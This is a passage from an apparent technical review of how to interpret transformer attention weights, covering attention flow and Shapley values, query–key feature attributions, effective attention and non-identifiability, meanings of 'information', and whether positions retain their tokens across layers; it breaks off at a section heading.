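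Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the result holds only for this payoff, which they think reflects the model's confidence but not its correctness. Even the connection to confidence is doubtful when the model answers at one position, because the total flow from all tokens is then 1 for every text. That position's link weights always sum to 1, and the layers below can always supply that amount.

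Metzger and colleagues also identified a gap in the proof. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assumed that blocking one token doesn't change the flow from others in the same layer. But tokens in the same layer can rely on the same limited-capacity links higher up. In the three-token example, token 1 can send 0.8 on its own but adds only 0.1 once tokens 2 and 3 are included, because they use most of the capacity into the answer position. The Shapley values calculated from the definition are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, rather than the separate flows of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5.

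Metzger and colleagues repair the result by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. Each token then adds exactly its own flow to any group it joins, so that flow is its Shapley value by definition. They call this correspondence trivial and rely on examples to show that the scores are useful.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found another problem. When a single flow is computed for all tokens together, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof requires, many different flows often reach the same maximum. In the example, token 1 could supply anything from 0.1 to 0.8 of the total of 1, with the other tokens supplying the rest. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty for coming close to a link's limits, which leaves exactly one best solution, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values for a game on the network.

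They also change how they compute the capacities. In one version, they multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average the result over heads. The capacities then depend on what the model predicts, which cannot be determined from the weights alone. One of their variants outperformed earlier methods in most of their tests on text classifiers.

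## Weights as the outcome of a match between two positions

Rollout, attention flow, and Ferrando and Voita's routes all start from attention weights that are already computed. The matching reading concerns the earlier step of comparing queries and keys, which determines how much weight each position gets.

### Heads that follow grammar

The older evidence for this reading comes from grammar. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, matched every word with the other word that received its largest attention weight. They compared these pairs with grammatical relations that linguists had marked in Wall Street Journal articles. In one head, a direct object's largest weight went to its verb 86.8 percent of the time, while always choosing the word two places to the left would be right 40.0 percent of the time. Another head linked words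 like "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, against 51.7 percent for the best fixed distance. BERT had learned these patterns from plain text, without grammatical labels.

When the direct-object head has nothing to match, as with words other than nouns, it puts most of the attention weight on the separator token. This is the no-op behaviour described earlier.

Not every relation has such a head. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4 percent, while always choosing the word at the best fixed distance scored 70.2. Across all relations, the best single head reached 34.5 percent, compared with 26.3 for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues got 77 percent by training a classifier on the weights of all the heads, together with word vectors, so the grammatical information in BERT's attention patterns is spread over many heads. Htut, Phang and Bordia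 (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, likewise found heads that specialized in some relations but none that could parse whole sentences much better than a trivial rule. They suspected that the weights reveal little of the syntactic information in BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes a study in which the weights between related words were close to uniform.

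Some evidence suggests that models depend on specialized attention heads. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that only a small fraction of the heads in a translation model had important linguistic roles, and that removing the unimportant heads did little harm.

A more basic problem is that an attention pattern shows that two words matched, but not what they matched on. A head that links objects to verbs might match grammatical roles, nouns with verbs they often accompany, or nouns with the nearest verb to the left. All three could produce much the same heatmap on ordinary sentences, so telling them apart requires breaking the attention score into its components.

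### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with a method they call QK attributions. It builds on features, which are directions in the residual stream that tend to be active on a recognisable kind of text, such as names of aunts. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large collection of features and approximates each vector with a few of them:

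$$x_i = \sum_m z_{im}\, u_m + b + e_i$$

Here $u_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $z_{im}$ is its activity at position $i$, $b$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the part the features don't capture.

Before the softmax, the score between reading position $i$ and source $j$ is $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, leaving out the usual scaling. This expression is bilinear: with one vector held fixed, it is linear in the other. One can therefore substitute the sums and multiply out the brackets:

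$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n z_{im}\, z_{jn}\,\big(u_m^T W_{QK}\, u_n\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } e$$

Each term pairs a feature at the reading position with a feature at the source. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes, the number in brackets depends only on the model's parameters and the feature directions, so it is the same for every text. If that number is 0.5 and the two features have activities of 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the number is negative, the pair lowers the score. The pair contributes nothing unless both features are active. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs affect the score most.

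A large model has thousands of heads, so one also needs to know which of them mattered for the answer. Kamath and colleagues find out with head loadings. Take a feature $s$ at source $j$ and a feature $t$ at position $i$ one layer later. The loading of head $h$ on the link between them is

$$z_{js}\, z_{it}\,\big(u_t^T W^h_{OV}\, u_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

A head's loading combines its attention weight with the effect of what the head carries. The scores in the mixing reading also do this, but a loading covers only one pair of features at a time. The sum of the loadings of all heads is the part of the link that runs through attention.

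The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore use features at every layer, so that no link runs through a chain of heads, although several heads in the same layer can still contribute to the same link. The drawback is that they can no longer treat feed-forward layers as linear, and the effects they calculate through those layers may hold only for the prompt being studied.

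### "Aunt Sally" and the opposite of "petit"

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier version of the method traced this answer to the first "Sally" but did not explain why the attention heads attended to it.

Head loadings pointed to a small set of heads, and two kinds of match explained most of their scores. One favoured names in general, and the other favoured names of aunts and uncles. The textbook induction head described earlier matches a repeated token, whereas these heads also matched on the kind of person named. Earlier heads had carried the information that Sally is an aunt to the position of "Sally". In those heads, "first name" features in the query matched features in the key for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

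To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise take over.

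When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", two separate matches contributed to the attention weight. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contributed little. One attention weight can therefore have several independent causes.

The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". Kamath and colleagues had suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they could not explain how those heads would do this only when the prompt requires an opposite. The attributions pointed to "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. Turning down the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself or similar words such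 as "peu" and "faible". Turning down the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied GPT-2 on an English prompt about the opposite of "large". Five key–query pairs in late layers accounted for 80 percent of the attribution from "large" features to the answer "small". In GPT-2, the "opposite" and "large" features both acted on the keys, so two models can produce an antonym through different matches.

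### Choosing among three answers

In the third case, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that carry "B" to the answer position match a "correct answer" feature, active on the tokens of the right option, with a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The constant part of the query also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

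Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" features in the keys, lowering them on option B and, in some runs, raising them on A or C. They report that the results confirmed the mechanism. They could not fully explain where the "correct answer" feature comes from, because the autoencoder's errors hid some of the feature's inputs.

*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that this cannot be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model cannot compute at the end of an option whether that option is correct, because no position can attend to later ones. But three Llama 3 models got at least 90 percent right on selected tasks whether the question or the options came first, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. The post acknowledges that these heads might work differently in the two cases.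 Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found strong signals of an option's correctness at the line break after it, which supports the idea that models compute such a feature when they can.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Haiku, makes the two findings easier to reconcile. It examined one of the answer-selecting heads on ordinary text and found that multiple-choice questions accounted for a small part of what the head does. In a sentiment task and in a dialogue, the head matched entirely different features, but in each case features at the source marked its content as relevant and features at the reading position indicated that such content was due. The "correct answer" feature and other features that mark relevance are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A head like this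 could answer questions in either order by matching different features, though nobody has tested that on the Llama models.

### Matches that are not similarities

One head in Luger and colleagues' study matches rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

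Another head gives more weight to things that do *not* belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is elsewhere. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the others. The residual stream vectors of countries and their own cities are somewhat alike, with an average cosine of 0.17. The average cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is about zero. So this head's matrices turn similarity in meaning into a lower attention weight.

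The same head was much harder to understand on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase with a weight of 0.87. The attributions suggested that an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a", and that these raised the score with the Ivory Coast feature. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so part of the original 0.87 must have depended on something more specific than the country not being Zambia.

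### Changing the output by changing where a head attends

If a feature can raise or lower a score, a token can affect the output without any of its content entering the head's sum. Suppose a change somewhere in the text turns the weights $a_j$ of a head into $a'_j$ and the projected values $f_j$ into $f'_j$. The change in the head's output is exactly

$$\sum_j a_j\,(f'_j - f_j) \;+\; \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, f'_j$$

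The left sum covers changes in content under the old weights, and the right sum covers changes in where the head attends. An account that freezes the attention patterns keeps only the left sum. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes them to calculate the direct effects between features exactly, and states that these effects leave out the features' influence on the patterns.

Consider a head that reads from the correct option, a wrong option and the first token of the text. Let the correct option's projected value add 1 to the lead of the right answer, the wrong option's subtract 1, and the first token's add nothing. Now someone inserts a sentence earlier in the prompt, and a feature that results from it lowers the correct option's score by 2:

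| Source | Effect on the lead at full weight | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | +1 | 3 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong option | −1 | 2 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.67 |
| First token | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |

The right answer led by 0.45 before the new sentence was added and now trails by 0.42. The head copied nothing from the new sentence, and the information it could copy from each option stayed the same. If we froze the attention patterns, we would calculate that the sentence had no effect through this head.

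Something very close to this happens in Haiku. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option questions that the model answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. In about 93 percent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option, but the answer-selecting heads often attended to the wrong one.

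The cause was a negative match. A query feature that is active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative lowered the score of positions with features for harmful content. This pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, while the query feature barely interacted with "correct answer". Turning down the query feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent, even when the researchers turned it down only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but restoring accuracy by changing only the queries is good evidence that the feature acts through the attention patterns.

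Kamath and colleagues found an even clearer case in a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts the answer depended on fairly generic content from "banana", which did not explain why the answers differed. The prompts differed in which heads carried that content. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they clashed. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Examining only what the heads copied from "banana" would have missed this comparison between the colour and the fruit.

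### Competition between positions

In the table above, the wrong option's score is 2 both before and after the new sentence. A list of QK attributions for that position would be identical in the two cases, but its weight more than doubles. The softmax makes only differences between scores count:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik})$$

Before the change, the correct option's score was 1 higher than the wrong one's, which gave it 2.7 times the weight. Afterwards its score was 1 lower, and the ratio was reversed. If the sentence had lowered both scores by 2, the correct option would still have had 2.7 times the weight of the wrong one, but both would have lost weight to the first token.

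Anthropic's experiments are consistent with this explanation. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option, which lowers that option's score, restored accuracy to 81 percent. Weakening the feature on the correct option should also have restored accuracy, but it did not do so reliably, perhaps because several features mark harmful content.

A term that combines a query feature with the constant part of the keys is the same for every source, if we ignore normalisation and word order. Because the weights depend only on differences between scores, such a term could be the largest in a list of attributions and still have no influence on the weights.

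Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores, not attention patterns. It can produce attributions for every position, including negative ones, but someone has to search them by hand for those that lowered a competing position's score. The problem is worse when a head follows an order of priority. A head can attend to A when A is present, and to B otherwise, by giving A the higher score. Luger and colleagues note that such logic is "invisible" to them because they study one pair of positions at a time.

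### Too many pairs and imperfect features

If 100 features are active at each of two positions, their attention score is a sum of 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, plus constants and errors. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests that most of these pairs are noise with no real effect after the softmax, and tries to learn which few to keep. That may not always work, because according to *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), some heads depend on a balance of positive and negative terms, which nobody can yet describe readably. The features that determine where a head attends can also differ from those it copies.

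A short, sensible list of feature pairs may not give a reliable rule for when a head attends. One head in Luger and colleagues' study connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the following digits, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested all of those years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

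The autoencoder's errors are harder to handle in an attention score than in a simple sum. Because the score is a product, whatever the features miss at one position interacts with everything at the other. Anthropic found that these errors interacted with the feature behind the wrong answers in ways it could not fully describe.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders by starting from a property they expect to matter. They collect queries $q$ with two sets of keys $k$, one that shares the property with the query and one that does not, and compute

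$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^T \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^T \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

If the two sets differ only in the property, everything else cancels, and the main directions of $\Delta C$ show where queries and keys encode it. Lee and colleagues applied this to prompts that put nine items in nine boxes and then ask, for example, which box holds the jam. Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B matched both the item's identity and its place in the order. Swapping one of these components between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had a negligible effect.

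The method did not explain all of the scores, but it does measure how much it leaves unexplained. In a similar experiment with categories such as fruits and animals, the intervention did not move all the attention either. The main drawback is that researchers must name the property in advance, so they will find only matches they already suspected.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the query and key matrices instead of the vectors. They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which responds to a single direction in the residual stream. Their formula also includes the distance $\tau$ between the two positions, which many models encode by a rotation $R_\tau$:

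$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T R_\tau W_K\, x_j$$

The same two pieces can therefore match strongly at one distance and weakly at another. For instance, a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks matched a query piece most strongly when the punctuation was some distance back in the text.

In one of the pairs they examined, the query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the key piece responds to the word "it", whether or not "it" is the verb's subject. In most sentences this match coincides with the grammatical relation between verb and subject, so the pair looks like a grammatical head of the kind that Clark and colleagues found in BERT. But it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

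## The sceptical view: weights alone do not show flow

All four readings treat a head's weights as a record of something the model did. Sceptics argue that the weights alone cannot support claims about flow. Their case once rested on 2019 experiments that found other weights that gave nearly the same prediction in recurrent classifiers. It now includes a proof that very different weights can give exactly the same output in a transformer.

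### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head reads from three sources with projected values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If it splits its weight equally between the first two, its output is

$$0.5\,(1,\,0) + 0.5\,(0,\,1) + 0\,(0.5,\,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

If it gives all its weight to the third source, the output is also (0.5, 0.5). Every later layer then receives the same input, so the prediction is the same too, even though the two heatmaps put weight on entirely different sources. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but different nonzero weights can also give the same output, as (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) do here.

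The example depends on the third value lying exactly between the other two. In long texts no such coincidence is necessary, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved. Write the weights of one reading position as a row $a$, and stack the projected values of the $n$ sources as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $aT$. A change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves both the output and the sum of the weights as they were if

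$$\tilde a\,T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0$$

Each projected value comes from a value vector with only $d_v$ entries, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ are independent. The conditions therefore give at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns, and the solution space has at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. Whenever $n > d_v + 1$, then, infinitely many sets of valid weights give the same output. In BERT, where $d_v$ is 64, this happens with 66 or more tokens. With 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions.

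When some weights are small, there is little room to change the weights without changing the output, because no weight can fall below zero. If the head in the example gives all its weight to the first source, its output is (1, 0), and no other valid weights produce that vector. A head that copies from one position with a weight near 1 may therefore have few real alternatives, unless the value at that position is a blend of the others.

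### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that makes no difference to the output. What remains is the effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - P(a)$$

where $P$ projects the weights onto the space of all changes with $\tilde a\,T = 0$. Both weightings in the example reduce to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. The peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers disappears, which fits the no-op account of that token.

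*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) repeated the comparison on BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention patterns by shape. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, patterns dominated by vertical stripes fell from 27.9 to 11.5 percent of the total. Patterns with blocks, in which the words of a sentence attend to one another, rose from 4.5 to 32.6 percent. The separator and punctuation generally lost weight, but the opening token, whose vector BERT's classifier uses, did not. This differs from the result with Kobayashi and colleagues' norms, which had made the opening token's contribution small too.

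Effective weights can be negative or larger than 1, so they are awkward to read as shares. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) remove only the part of the weights that does not affect the output and also sums to zero. The remaining weights, which they call efficient attention, still sum to 1. These weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove otherwise. For example, if the values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 10 and the weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, the efficient weights are about −0.05, 0.06 and 0.99.

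### Whether non-uniqueness matters for routes

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The scores are products of queries and keys with $d_k$ entries each, so a head's full table of scores has rank at most $d_k$. Most tables of weights could not come from such scores. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and, for each review of 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 alternative attention patterns that left the head's output unchanged. All of these patterns would have needed a score table of rank above 64, which the head's queries and keys cannot produce.

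They drew these alternatives at random, so the test does not rule out an alternative that the head could have reached, and they still consider the weights prone to being non-unique. Shorter keys restrict the possible patterns further. Their classifiers lost no accuracy on the reviews with shorter keys, scoring 0.803 with keys of 64 entries and 0.884 with keys of a single entry.

A simpler reply is to ask how the output would change if a source had a different value. If the first value in the example changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the weights stay fixed, the head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) now outputs (1, 0.5), while the head with weights (0, 0, 1) still outputs (0.5, 0.5). In general, if the projected value of source $j$ changes by $\Delta$ and the weights stay the same, the head's output changes by $a_j \Delta$, so the weight is the fraction of the change that reaches the output.

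The two heads therefore copy from different places, although their output on the original text doesn't show it. Non-uniqueness is a good argument against using weights to explain a particular output, but the weights can still be read as routing. Effective attention describes the routing less accurately here than the raw weights do. If read as routing, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) implies that a third of any change to the first source gets through, when the true figure is half for one head and nothing for the other.

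In a real model, replacing a token changes its key as well as its value, so the weights move too. A clean test has to change the value alone. Still, if one may choose the inputs freely, outputs can be enough to determine the weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives a procedure for a single head whose inputs are vectors with $d$ entries:

1. Feed in each of the $d$ basis vectors, which have a single 1 and otherwise zeros, as a text of one token. Its weight must be 1, so the output is its value.
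2. Feed in a vector of zeros and all the basis vectors together. These $d + 1$ tokens are just few enough for the output to fix the weights uniquely.
3. Divide each basis vector's weight by the weight on the vector of zeros and take the logarithm. Because the vector of zeros always scores 0, this gives the basis vector's score.

*The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) proves a theorem about recovering score matrices from the function that a whole stack of simplified attention layers computes, under conditions that nearly all parameter settings meet. Both results show that non-uniqueness on one input need not persist across many. But neither makes the heatmap of one text easier to interpret, and a language model's tokens are not arbitrary vectors.

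### Three meanings of "information"

People who read weights as flow usually say that attention moves "information". A weight of 0.8 is not 0.8 bits, however, and in Shannon's theory a single heatmap doesn't have an information content at all. Shannon information concerns a range of cases and a particular message $M$, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The information that a signal $X$ carries about $M$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about it:

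$$I(M; X) = H(M) - H(M \mid X)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, calculated over all the texts the model might receive. The word can also refer to a source's linear contribution, the vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ that it adds to a head's output, or to its causal effect, how much the answer changes when the source does.

A small example shows how all of these differ. Suppose a head's output has two entries, and later layers use only the sign of the second entry. The first source holds the vector (4, 0) in every text. The second source holds (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the third holds (0, 1) or (0, −1). The two options are equally likely in each case, and the two sources vary independently.

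| Source | Attention weight | Length of contribution | Bits about the source in the output | Effect of reversing the source's sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Reverses the answer |

The first source has the largest weight and the longest contribution but conveys no information, because it never varies. The other two convey one bit each, and only the third matters to the answer. Cutting the third source's weight to 0.0001 would still leave its full bit in the output, because this head adds no noise that could obscure it.

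This is a problem for real networks too. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, notes that it is hard to give "information" a practical meaning when the input determines a network's vectors. Murphy therefore added noise to the output of each of the 36 heads in a small vision transformer and trained the network with a penalty on how much the heads transmit. The penalty gives an upper limit on the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

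Without any attention between image patches, the model classified 69.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 78.2 percent for an ordinary model. Communicating about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more, so a small amount of information can improve accuracy substantially. But these numbers measure the total information a head writes, not how much came from each source, and they apply to a model trained to limit communication.

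Even Shannon information can mislead when it is measured on one link at a time. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019), which is mainly concerned with the brain, describes a network that sends a bit $M$ over two links. One link carries a random bit $Z$, and the other carries $M \oplus Z$, which is 1 if $M$ and $Z$ differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither link alone gives any information about $M$, but a node that receives both can work it out exactly. Measuring each link separately would make the message seem to vanish and then reappear.

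Venkatesh and colleagues' solution is to say that a link $E$ carries information about $M$ if there is some set $S$ of other links, active at the same time, for which

$$I(M;\, X_E \mid X_S) > 0$$

Under this definition, information about the message cannot disappear from all the links and reappear later. However, the link carrying only the random bit $Z$ also counts as carrying information about $M$. A causal test distinguishes this link from the one carrying $M \oplus Z$, because changing $M$ changes $M \oplus Z$ but not $Z$.

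Work on transformers uses the word "information" in other ways, none of which refers to a number of bits. *InfoFlow* (2026) tracks an "information set" for each position, which lists the input positions whose content has reached it. Brunner and colleagues measure "information mixing" by how sensitive a position's vector is to small changes in each input token. Ferrando and Voita identify information flow routes by comparing the directions and lengths of vectors.

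A token's attention weight and its contribution to the output can also differ in models that process images and text. *Focus Matters* (2026) found a phase of processing in which the total weight on low-attention tokens drops sharply, but their values still contribute noticeably to the attention output.

Defenders of attention weights can accept most of this criticism. Reading weights as routing or mixing does not require measuring information in bits, because each weight has an exact meaning as a coefficient in a sum. But under this criticism, moving from one reading to another requires a test. For example, a source's large contribution does not by itself show that the model got the answer there.

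### A correct model with an unreadable map

In a small enough model, an attention heatmap can show the computation almost perfectly. *InfoFlow* trained a transformer to add the numbers at the first three positions of a sequence, and on average the model gave each of those positions a weight of 1/3 and every other position zero. Two posts published on a personal website in June 2026, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* and *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describe a model whose heatmap was just as readable at first but was no longer readable when the task grew.

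The model receives a string of memory bits followed by an address, and must output the bit stored at that address. One attention layer cannot do this, because the query at the final position depends only on the token there, and the rest of the address is at other positions. With two layers, the first can gather the address and the second can fetch the bit. When the memory was small, a head at the final position put almost all its weight on the correct memory cell.

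With a larger memory, the two-layer model stayed only slightly above chance, even when it was wider or trained for longer. A third layer solved the task. To check which cell the deeper model reads, the author flipped one memory bit at a time. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output to match about 99.5 percent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5 percent of the time. So the model almost always reads the correct cell, but for most addresses, the attention weights at the final position were barely concentrated on that cell.

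Patching made the route visible again. The author ran the model on an input with the addressed bit flipped, restored the original residual stream at one layer and position, and checked whether the original answer came back. Repeating this across layers and positions showed the bit's value moving from its memory cell towards the final position. Two simpler explanations of the mechanism failed, namely that a particular layer refines a lookup that earlier layers begin, and that each head handles a different share of the addresses.

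This is one toy study on a personal site, and the posts leave the model's exact size and the detailed measurements to a book chapter. The result also supports a weaker claim than the title of the second post suggests. Only attention moves content between positions, so the bit must have travelled along links in the attention patterns, even if many of them had small weights. The posts compare patching only with the raw heatmaps, and do not report whether rollout or contribution weights would have found the route. The flip test shows which cell the answer depends on, but not the path the bit took.

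*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tested whether one can recover the causal structure of data from a transformer trained on it. Attention scores recovered it much more accurately in one-layer models than in deep ones, where they revealed little. Yet a method that traces relevance back from the output showed that the deep models had learned the structure better than the one-layer models on the harder datasets. This fits the drop after the first layer in Abnar and Zuidema's small model.

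### Weights as a source of hypotheses

Few sceptics want to stop looking at attention weights. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw heatmaps as unreliable causal explanations but notes that people still use them widely to debug and analyse models. Brunner and colleagues offer effective attention as a diagnostic tool to use alongside the weights. The objection in the pointer posts is to calling something "the lookup head" without a causal test, and a heatmap can still suggest which head to test.

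*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a case in which attention weights only partly matched the positions that affected the output. The transformer was trained on a problem in number theory, and each input position corresponded to a whole number. Several heads concentrated their attention on small primes, especially 11 and 13, and patching confirmed that prime positions were important in general. The position for 13 had the second-largest effect on the output, but the position for 11 was not among the top ten. The top ten did include the positions for 9, 25 and 26, which are not prime and received negligible attention. The position for 31 had the largest effect, although the head used for comparison gave it a weight of less than 0.01.

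## Does a position still stand for its own token in later layers

Attention heatmaps label their rows and columns with the words of the input, but after the first layer each position also holds content from other positions. If a head in layer 20 gives the position labelled "cabinets" a weight of 0.6, the head does read from that position, but it may not be attending to the word "cabinets".

Brunner and colleagues list three research habits that assume a position still represents its own token in later layers. Researchers read a weight between two vectors as attention between two words, add up the weights on one position across layers as if it held the same thing in each, and probe a position's vector for properties of its word without checking how much information about the word remains. Brunner and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways, and the results at first seem to conflict.

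### Recovering a token and measuring its share

The first test was whether a hidden vector reveals which token its position started with. It used BERT and 408 short texts, with an average of 58 tokens. For each layer, a linear map was trained to predict a position's input embedding from its hidden vector. The token in the same text whose embedding was closest to the prediction was taken as the answer. Random guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time. In the last layer, the map identified 93 percent of the tokens.

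The task is made easier by having only a few dozen candidates per text. The input embeddings also encode position, so a trace of position alone could identify the right candidate. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier research had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

For the second test, which they call Hidden Token Attribution, they measured how strongly the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ in layer $l$ responds to small changes in each input embedding $x_i$:

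$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_k\|}$$

A token's median contribution to its own position fell from 30.6 percent after the first layer to 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. It usually remained the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. Nouns, verbs and adjectives kept a larger share of their own content than determiners and prepositions did.

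These shares look low partly because the formula adds the lengths of the contributions instead of adding the vectors first. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that about 19 percent of an average vector comes from other positions in each layer, whereas Hidden Token Attribution gives 69 percent after the first layer. For example, a position's own token might contribute a vector of length 1, and 57 other tokens might each contribute one of length 0.04, all in perpendicular directions. Adding the lengths gives the others a total of 2.28, which leaves the position's own token with 30 percent. Adding the vectors first, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, gives the others a combined length of 0.30, and the own token's share rises to 77 percent. The two studies differ in other ways too, but this choice alone could produce a gap of that size.

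A token can be easy to identify even if it makes up only a small share of a hidden vector, because a small component is enough if it has its own direction. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models turn different texts into different hidden vectors. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input text from the hidden vectors.

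Being able to recover a token from a position's vector doesn't justify labeling that position with the token on a heatmap. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that each vector in a model that generates text depends on the whole text up to that position. If recoverability were enough for a position to stand for a token, a late position could stand for every token before it. The proof also doesn't require the differences between vectors to be large enough for any head to use.

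### Names and words that replace their fragments

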